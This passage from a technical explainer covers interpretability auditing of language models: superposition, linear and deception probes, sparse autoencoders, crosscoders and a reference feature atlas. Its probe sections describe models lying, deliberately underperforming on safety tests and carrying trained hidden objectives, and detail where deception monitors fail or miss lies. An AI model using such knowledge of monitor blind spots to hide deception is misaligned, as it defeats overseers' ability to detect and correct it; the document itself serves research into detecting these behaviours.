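In this example, raising the threshold to 0.6 would work much better, with an average of fewer than one false hit per token and one missed feature about every 23 tokens. But this assumes that the active features are equally strong, and real features are not. A feature at strength 0.3 would usually fall below either threshold. Strong features also add more noise. If four of the 64 active features had strength 10, the noise would rise to 0.34 and a threshold of 0.5 would let through roughly 68,000 false hits.

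Real directions aren't random either, because training tends to give related features similar directions. A false hit is therefore more likely to be a feature related to an active one, such as gorillas in a text about chimpanzees. In toy models, training also places features that seldom occur together in opposite directions, so their interference is negative and a threshold filters it out. But training mainly changes which features overlap, and can't reduce the total overlap by much. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total, which for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions works out to a typical overlap of 0.016 per pair, almost exactly what random directions have.

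An auditor who knew every feature's direction could also improve the readout by searching for the smallest set of features that together account for the activation, instead of reading each direction separately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, a 2026 paper, shows that the number of features a model can store and read linearly can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided that few are active at once. The number of dimensions needed rises much faster with the number of features active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, it grows nearly with the square of that number for a single linear readout that handles every combination, but only roughly in proportion to it for a search, if the directions are suitably arranged. The auditor doesn't start out knowing the directions, though, so researchers train sparse autoencoders to estimate them.

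### Presence, inventory, comparison and cause

An auditor running a presence query reads only one direction, so a false hit at any given token is very unlikely, but audits can cover a lot of text. Under the original assumptions, a million tokens would produce about 32 false hits for a single concept. If the concept was present at ten of those tokens, about three quarters of the hits would be wrong.

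Superposition gives the auditor more reasons to doubt a negative answer, which shows only that one kind of reading fell below a threshold. A feature that is present may be too weak to pass the threshold, or other features may have cancelled it, as features 1 and 3 cancelled each other in the pentagon. It may also need a non-linear readout. Shi and colleagues describe a case with two yes-or-no features in one dimension, where the activation is the first feature minus the second. A ReLU readout recovers both features unless they occur together, while a linear readout explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are. An auditor using a linear classifier might therefore conclude that the model represents these features poorly, even though a slightly different readout would recover them almost perfectly.

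An auditor making an inventory query needs every direction and has to expect some false entries. Missing entries are also hard to infer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that in narrow trained models, some features get sizeable vectors while others get almost none, even when all the features are equally important. So an auditor who finds one feature cannot assume that the model also represents others that seem just as useful.

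Comparing two models can mislead an auditor because the models may store the same features with different overlaps. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis by Liu and others (2026) of several common measures of similarity between activations. Two networks with identical features could score lower than two networks that shared only some of their features. An auditor comparing a model before and after retraining could therefore mistake a rearrangement of existing features for new features.

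Interference also affects queries about cause. Suppose an auditor deletes feature 1 from the pentagon by removing the part of the activation that lies along its direction. If feature 2 is active at strength 1, its reading drops to 0.90, while feature 3's would drop to 0.35. In the example with a million random directions, a typical feature would lose only about 1 part in 4,096 of its strength. Features closely related to the deleted one are most at risk because they overlap with it more. If a model behaves differently after an auditor deletes "deception", the auditor should check that the deletion did not also weaken neighbouring concepts such as fiction or secrecy. Deleting a whole neuron is cruder because it affects every feature that uses the neuron.

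Queries about regularities have a similar problem. An auditor might look for a rule in the weights by calculating how strongly one feature feeds into another, but overlapping directions can produce a non-zero connection where the model has learned no rule. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the model's general rules.

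### Evidence from large models

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in toy networks, but they were unsure how far their results apply to real ones. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that large models provide direct evidence of superposition. Researchers have extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model's activations have far fewer dimensions than it has features, so the features' directions must overlap.

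This evidence is weaker than it looks because the features came from a sparse autoencoder, and researchers choose how many entries an autoencoder has when they train it. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of these autoencoders, that many entries probably overlap and that having 30 million entries would not show that 30 million features exist. Barez and colleagues add that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

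Other evidence comes from how models improve with size. In 2025, Liu and others used a toy model to predict that loss would fall in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions if superposition was strong. They fitted a curve to openly available language models and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, fairly close to the predicted 1. But they treated each token as a feature and examined only the final component, which turns activations into token probabilities. As Shi and colleagues point out, the analysis did not measure the intermediate layers, where auditors usually look.

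Researchers have also disputed whether training leads networks to compute with overlapping features as well as store them. In 2025, Braun and others trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which seemed to show that the neurons were shared. Bhagat and others (2026) then found that the task had accidentally mixed the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the experiment on the corrected task. With the usual squared-error penalty, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the network learned to share neurons. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Training can therefore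 produce shared computation, but the outcome depends on the penalty, and developers train language models with neither of these penalties.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses superposition, because they have other possible causes. Features may lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Lecomte and others showed in 2024 that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights may favour the same neuron for several features, and training can then preserve that overlap. Gurnee's team interpreted the compound-word neurons in Pythia as superposition but did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition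 in large language models a hypothesis.

Under any of these explanations, a list of neurons is a poor substitute for a list of features. Which explanation is right matters more for how accurately an auditor could read the features. A good enough method could read each feature without interference if the features fit into the model's dimensions at right angles. If they are in superposition, linear readings will contain some interference even when the auditor has exactly the right directions.

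## Testing for a concept the auditor names

An auditor testing for one concept needs only one direction, and can estimate it from labelled examples. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the concept is present. Linear probes are a type of probing classifier, a family of methods that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists among the prominent ways of analysing language models.

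### Fitting a linear probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build a probe for deception, following a method by Goldowsky-Dill and others (2025). They feed about 200 short factual statements to the model as if the model had written them. Each statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The label records which instruction preceded the statement. The statement is the same both times, so its wording can't distinguish the two cases. The researchers also drop the last five tokens, so the text used for the probe ends before it is clear whether the statement is true.

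They then run the model, record the residual stream at one layer, and average it over the remaining tokens of the statement. This gives one activation, h, per example. Logistic regression turns it into a probability:

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list containing one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. To score a new reply, the auditor records its activation at the same layer, computes w · h + b, and flags the reply if the result exceeds a threshold.

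A simpler method sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. Heidari and colleagues built their test direction from 16 pairs of prompts by taking a difference of class means like this one. This method and logistic regression can disagree even on tiny datasets. Suppose three honest replies have activations (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and three deceptive ones have (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4). The class means differ only in the first number, so the simpler method uses only that number to compare replies. It is 0, 2 and 4 for the honest replies and 2, 4 and 6 for the deceptive ones, so the classes overlap. Logistic regression instead uses the first number minus the second, which is 0 for every honest reply and 2 for every deceptive one.

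That perfect separation relies on the two numbers rising and falling together. An honest reply in an unfamiliar style might have the activation (0, −2). Logistic regression would give it a score of 2, the same as the deceptive replies, while the difference of means would give it 0. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports a similar problem in real models, where fitted probes picked up features specific to one task, while differences of means kept the features the tasks shared.

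Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced the difference of means as a probe for truth and concluded that it identified truth directions better than other linear probes. But in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), it averaged 0.41 on four sets of lies, and logistic regression averaged 0.47. Both did worse than guessing, so the choice between them was not the main problem.

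### Concept activation vectors

A probe detects a concept but doesn't measure whether the concept affects the output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) added a test for this and applied it to image classifiers. Its main example is whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then fits a linear classifier to the network's activations for both sets at one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. It is the probe's w, scaled to length 1.

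Let f(x) be the activation for a picture x, and let h now stand for the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for "zebra". The sensitivity of the score to stripes is a directional derivative:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient, ∇h, gives how quickly the zebra score changes along each axis. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activation 0.1 towards stripes raises the score by about 0.04. If the gradient were (0.8, −0.6), S would be 0, and a small move towards stripes would not affect the zebra score even if the probe detected stripes perfectly.

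Kim and colleagues report the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. This number is easy to understand, but a negligible effect counts as much as a large one. Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and accept a concept only if the shares differ consistently from one half.

Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the vector matches its name. Sorting pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector made from photographs of chief executives ranked pinstripes first, so an auditor using that vector to look for executives might be detecting suits instead.

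The formula also applies to a language model if h computes the score of a particular next token, such as "reject" in a model that screens job applications. But it describes only how very small changes affect the output of h, and removing a concept entirely could have a different effect.

### Has the probe learned the concept itself?

Activations usually preserve a lot of information about the input. A flexible enough classifier could therefore learn a concept from the labelled examples even if the model had never represented it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. ELMo had no reason to represent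 these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good without the control task, which shows how much the large one can memorise. This is a good reason to use simple probes, although even the linear one learned 71% of the random tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Barez and colleagues explain that low selectivity leaves open whether the model represents the concept, and isn't evidence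 that it doesn't.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

Random tags for words would also be a poor control for deception, which is not a property of single words. A better control preserves whichever shortcut the auditor suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control for one such shortcut, an activation's position in the model's written reasoning. The control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another, so they detected more than position. An auditor could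 similarly shuffle deception labels among replies on the same topic.

### Is the model using the concept?

A selective probe may still find information that the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, another early language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. A probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on that property. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a concept therefore needs a query that tests the concept's causal effect on the model's output.

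Steering can also work where a probe fails. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe on the last token of the prompt barely predicted which replies would be deceptive. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on honest and deceptive cases, was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet when Luikham took a direction for fabrication from that same token and subtracted it from the model's activations, 86% of the fabricated replies became honest, compared with 35% for random directions. There were few such scenarios, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large. Probes on the tokens of the reply reached a balanced accuracy of 0.93, but directions from those tokens were worse for steering. An auditor therefore can't assume that the best place to read a concept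 is also the best place to change it.

### Probes for lying and deception

Goldowsky-Dill and others trained their probe on simple facts and then tested it on more elaborate deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on such datasets, which is surprisingly good given its basic training data. But it also flagged some completely honest replies, and later work found that similar probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

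Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The probe scored 0.984 when the model was explicitly instructed to convince a user of something false about itself, but only 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged this answer as deceptive, perhaps because honesty was out of character for the role.

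Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. Picking the best wording for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but this required labelled examples from that dataset. Probes trained directly on a dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations do differ between honest and deceptive replies, but it is hard to find the right direction without examples of the same kind of lie.

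Kretschmar and others (2025) built Liars' Bench to test this kind of transfer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as containing 72,863 lies and honest replies from four openly available models, in seven datasets. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no pressure to lie. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions performed close to chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

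Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on other lies and tested them on four of these datasets with a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. For comparison, they also trained probes on half of each dataset, reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive. The AUROCs for logistic regression at the deeper of two layers were:

| Lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same dataset |
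|---|---|---|
| Making a false claim about itself, as instructed | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 means the probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its output would raise the score to 0.87, but an auditor without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a score below 0.5 doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth.

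For Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on denials of hazardous knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at the model's middle layer and got 0.936. That higher score could come largely from detecting denials rather than lies, because 125 of the 139 lies in the dataset were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Their probe also flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. It ranked them above most honest answers in the same dataset, but below the highest-scoring 1% of ordinary replies.

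A control for wording compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all with the same wording, "I do not know the answer." The probe scored 0.779, slightly above the 97.5th percentile for random directions (0.733). This is some evidence of a signal beyond the wording, but the lies and honest replies answered different questions, which may explain part of the score.

Labels can also be wrong when they record what the model was told to do rather than what it did. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models and got AUROCs of at least 0.998 on simple instructed lies. But in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probes scored these examples just as highly as real lies, so they may have been detecting the instruction to lie, or an intention to deceive that the model failed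 to carry out.

Broader training data seems to help with some of these failures, at least when it includes something close to the lies the auditor will encounter. Kumar's probe for the largest model fell to chance when the model wrote like a pirate or in other unusual styles, but after training on four such styles, it averaged 0.983 on four others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly reports that probes for ordinary falsehoods missed sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user against its own knowledge, while a probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did well on all of them. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on English lies scored perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, though only on small models that had been told to lie.

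Lies that a model has learned through training are harder to detect. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors on 13 model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Detectors had improved on lies prompted by instructions or incentives as models became more capable. On the model organisms, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse, so training can leave a concept unreadable by a given probe. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

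### Rare lies in a million replies

Suppose a probe is much better than these, detecting 99% of deceptive replies and flagging only 1% of honest ones. An auditor runs it on a million replies, of which 100 are deceptive:

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 99 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The total number of flags wouldn't show whether there were any lies either. If all million replies were honest, the probe would flag about 10,000, give or take about 100 by chance. The 99 correct flags would change the total by only about as much as chance does. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

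Existing probes are further from this. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the best of six detectors caught 47% of lies. In the example, 47 of 10,046 flags would be correct. These numbers matter because companies have begun to use probes on live systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) mentions work at Google to add them to deployed Gemini models.

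If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, applying it to the 10,098 flagged replies would leave about 98 lies and 100 false alarms. But two probes on the same activations are unlikely to make independent errors, since both might flag fiction. The auditor could also use prompts that make lying more likely. If 100 of 1,000 replies were lies, the original probe would flag 99 of them and only 9 honest replies.

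The false-alarm rate depends on which honest replies the auditor measures it on. One of Al Zami and colleagues' detectors flagged 1% of ordinary replies but 95% of honest denials of knowledge. If a model often has good reason to say it doesn't know something, the 1% figure would greatly understate how often the detector raises false alarms.

### Questions an auditor can label

More labelled data would fix many of these problems, but for deception it can be unclear what the labels should be. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be reacting to the name without trying to make the user believe anything. A model told to play a liar may only be acting. A prompt can also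 change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. To tell these cases apart, the researchers suggest varying the situation and checking how the model's behaviour changes, but this is slow for every kind of example.

Auditors can sometimes avoid labelling lies. Al Zami and colleagues had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the model being tested could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial of knowledge after each question. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a direction for false denials. Among replies with identical wording, this direction separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on a fourth.

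An auditor can use a probe to test only for concepts they have thought of and can label. The probes trained on other lies missed the denials of hazardous knowledge, even though the activations contained enough information for a probe trained on labelled denials to find most of them. The researchers had reason to train that probe only because they already knew that models sometimes falsely deny having knowledge.

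## Learning a dictionary of features without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from activations alone, without the named concept or labels that a probe needs. The method assumes that each activation is a sum of only a few of these directions. An auditor can run an inventory query by giving the autoencoder an activation, and it returns a short list of directions with a strength for each.

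### Encoder, decoder and loss

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out the usual design. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, and a decoder turns the strengths into a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies every direction by its strength, sums the results and adds a constant. Lieberum and colleagues call each dictionary entry a latent, because it may not match a feature the model uses. The list f is much longer than x, but the function σ sets most of the entries in f to zero.

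Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × penalty

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The penalty grows as the list of strengths becomes less sparse, and λ sets its weight. Some pressure towards sparsity is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can build the same activation in many ways, all with the same reconstruction error.

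Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can reconstruct the activation exactly from the first two directions, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with strength 2. The second reconstruction has a lower penalty whether the penalty is on total strength (2λ instead of 2.8λ) or on the number of active latents (λ instead of 2λ).

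That is the right choice if the model has one feature along (0.6, 0.8). If the model instead has two features that often occur together, the autoencoder may merge them into one entry.

### Enforcing sparsity

Early sparse autoencoders combined ReLU with an L1 penalty on total strength, which makes the strengths too low. For example, if the third direction's true strength is 2 and the penalty weight λ is 0.2, the loss from using that direction at strength s is (2 − s)² + 0.2s, which is lowest at s = 1.9.

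A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With K = 1, only the 2.0 remains, at its full value. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated it is. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some can have more latents than others.

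Lieberum and colleagues used a third function, JumpReLU, which has a separate learned threshold for each latent. It leaves strengths above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. With every threshold at 1.7, the strengths in the example become 0, 0 and 2.0. ReLU could also set the first two to zero if the encoder subtracted 1.7 from every strength, but the third would then fall to 0.3. Larger encoder weights could correct this at one strength, but not at others.

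JumpReLU autoencoders usually have an L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its strength. This avoids shrinking the strengths but still discourages weak latents. If a latent's direction is at right angles to the other active ones, dropping it adds the square of its strength to the error and removes λ from the penalty, so the loss falls if the latent is weaker than √λ. One of Lieberum and colleagues' autoencoders had λ = 0.0006, with activations scaled to an average squared length of 1. The cut-off would be about 0.024, so a feature would have to account for at least 0.06% of a typical activation's squared length. Actual training follows this rule only roughly, but an auditor looking for a faint signal, such as a slight suspicion of being tested, can't assume that the dictionary includes it.

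### Measuring the reconstruction

The standard measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the autoencoder does no better than always predicting the average. Researchers report FVU alongside the average number of active latents, since allowing more active latents is an easy way to lower the error.

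FVU treats errors of the same size alike, whether or not later layers depend on the part of the activation that is wrong. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and record how much its loss (prediction error) rises. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVUs in the residual stream and in the outputs of attention and feed-forward components, but the residual stream reconstructions consistently raised the loss more. They suggest this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas a single component contributes only a small part of it.

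Both measures also depend on the text. Across the collections they tested, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction raised the loss least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, perhaps because the autoencoders' training text was mostly English. An auditor studying a model's behaviour in Polish should therefore measure the error on Polish text.

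A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the latents match the model's features, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of quality. One partial remedy is to penalise changes in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, added this penalty to the loss while briefly training some of their autoencoders further. The penalty favours latents that matter for the output, but several different sets of latents could still do equally well.

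### What a record contains

A latent's place in the model, decoder direction, encoder weights and threshold are fixed. The rest of its record comes from running the model on text or from further calculation. Neuronpedia, an open-source site that hosts many of these dictionaries, shows the passages that activate a latent most strongly, the share of tokens on which it is active, and the output tokens its direction promotes. Users can also enter their own text to see where the latent activates.

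Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an announcement of the dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues trained, gives the example of a latent for online scams and fraudulent emails. In the sample passages, the latent is active on words such as "defrauding" and "Nigerian Prince".

This is a better record than LARQL's because a latent's direction can use every number in the activation, while each LARQL entry is a single neuron. But it doesn't include the rule that activates the latent or show how the latent affects the model's behaviour. The favoured output tokens are only a hint of that effect, since later layers may transform the direction before it reaches the output.

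The records also reflect the text that researchers chose for training. Hussein and colleagues mapped the 16,384 latents in their Gemma catalogue and found that many concerned programming, which they attributed to the training data. A concept that is rare in that text may have no latent, even if the model represents it well.

### Open releases

Training a dictionary takes far more data than fitting a probe. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens, while the deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues described needed about 200 statements. Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes of disk space, but Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as computing them again.

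Google has published the two largest collections:

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights | Gemma 3 with 270 million to 27 billion weights |
| Layers | All for the two smaller models, three for the largest | All |
| Latents per dictionary | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |
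| Weights trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The first collection has more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, and training it took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The second took about five times as much storage and adds versions trained further on chat conversations. These matter because auditors usually investigate chat models. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the guide to one part of the second collection, generally recommends dictionaries of about 64,000 or 256,000 latents with 30 to 60 active per token.

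Goodfire, an interpretability company, released dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B in January 2025. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses the 70B dictionary, which covers only layer 50, so an auditor can't use it to look for a feature that appears and disappears in earlier layers. Neuronpedia also lists dictionaries for newer models, including Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and several versions of Qwen. Researchers have started to use these collections together. For example, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applies dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2 and from Qwen Scope, Alibaba's collection, to pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

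Anyone auditing a model that these collections cover can use an existing dictionary, but a new model needs a new one. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues would now rather see the tools used on practical problems and tested against simple alternatives.

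### Crosscoders

Separate dictionaries are awkward for comparing models. Latent 5,000 in one has no connection to latent 5,000 in another, so the auditor first has to match the entries. Lindsey and others proposed crosscoders in 2024 to avoid this. A crosscoder learns one list of strengths for several sets of activations. For models A and B processing the same text, and leaving out the decoders' constants, it computes:

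z = σ(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A z and x̂_B = D_B z

Each latent has a single strength and a separate direction in each model. Training no longer fixes the length of these directions at 1, so the length measures how much the latent contributes to that model's activations. A latent whose direction is long in B and has almost no length in A seems to be specific to B.

The sets of activations can also come from different layers of one model, as in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers at a time, so that a feature spread over several layers could have one entry instead of four.

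An L1 penalty can create false differences between models. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in a retrained model and 0.2 in the original, and the penalty weight λ is 0.5. The penalty applies to the latent's contribution to each model, and minimising the loss reduces each contribution by λ/2 = 0.25, stopping at zero. The contributions become 0.75 and 0, so the latent looks new although the original model already had the feature. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) cites work from 2025 that found misleading model-specific latents in crosscoders with this penalty, and uses BatchTopK instead.

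### A shared atlas for several models

Auditors have to retrain a crosscoder each time they add a model. Wu and Che instead propose a reference feature atlas, a dictionary that researchers train and label once for a panel of models and then reuse for new models.

They used five models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one atlas on all except Mistral and another on all except Qwen, each with 65,536 latents. As in a crosscoder, each atlas has an encoder that takes the activations of its four models on the same text and produces one list of latent strengths. A separate decoder for each model then reconstructs that model's activations from the list.

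To add a fifth model, Wu and Che leave the atlas unchanged and fit only a linear decoder from its feature strengths to the new model's activations. The new model's activations never enter the encoder, so the atlas predicts them from the panel models' activations on the same text, and the auditor has to run all five models. Wu and Che then subtract the prediction from the new model's activations and train a second sparse autoencoder on the remainder. If the new model's activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the atlas predicts (1.2, 0), the second autoencoder has to account for (0, 1.6).

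An atlas record includes a number for each model, based on the length of the latent's direction in that model. For one latent, which Wu and Che's labelling model described as phishing, tracking and other deceptive or harmful requests, the number is 0.59 for Llama, 0.46 for Gemma, 0.74 for OLMo, 0.49 for Mistral and only 0.13 for Qwen. We can't infer much from this about how Qwen represents or handles such requests, because its numbers are also low for harmless latents. It has 0.14 for a latent about robots and futuristic machines, and 0.15 for one about phrases like "allowed him to".

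Wu and Che measured both the FVU and the rise in loss when the atlas reconstruction replaced a model's activations:

| Model | Atlas without Mistral: FVU | Rise in loss | Atlas without Qwen: FVU | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.73 (held out) | 1.04 (held out) |
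| Mistral | 0.59 (held out) | 0.27 (held out) | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Even for panel models, the atlas misses between 31% and 53% of the variance. Much of this missing variance doesn't seem to matter for predicting the next token, since Qwen has the highest error on its panel and one of the smallest rises in loss. The held-out models do worse on both measures. A rise in loss of 0.27 means the probability of the correct next token falls by about 24% on a typical token, and a rise of 1.04 means it falls by about 65%.

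Wu and Che attribute the poor result for held-out Qwen to features that the other four models lack. They point out that the atlas with Qwen on its panel reconstructs Qwen much better, so the method can represent it. But that atlas's encoder takes in Qwen's own activations. Holding Qwen out removes both this input and Qwen's influence on the dictionary, so the gap between the two atlases doesn't cleanly measure unique features. Qwen's activations also have a few extremely large entries, which are hard to reconstruct and may not correspond to concepts.

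### Finding planted objectives

To test the second dictionary, Wu and Che trained both held-out models to pursue hidden objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycles and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They collected transcripts in which the objective appeared and others in which it didn't, and trained the second dictionary on the remainders from both sets. They then ranked the dictionary's latents by how much more active each was when the objective appeared.

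For comparison, they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each altered Mistral model, and a crosscoder on each altered Mistral model paired with Llama. They didn't train these baselines for Qwen.

| Method | Training for each new model | Average rank of the best latent for the objective | Median activation ratio, top six latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 400 million tokens | 12 ± 6 | 9.7 |
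| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 ± 5 | 10.7 |
| Atlas and second dictionary | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 ± 0 | 8.5 |

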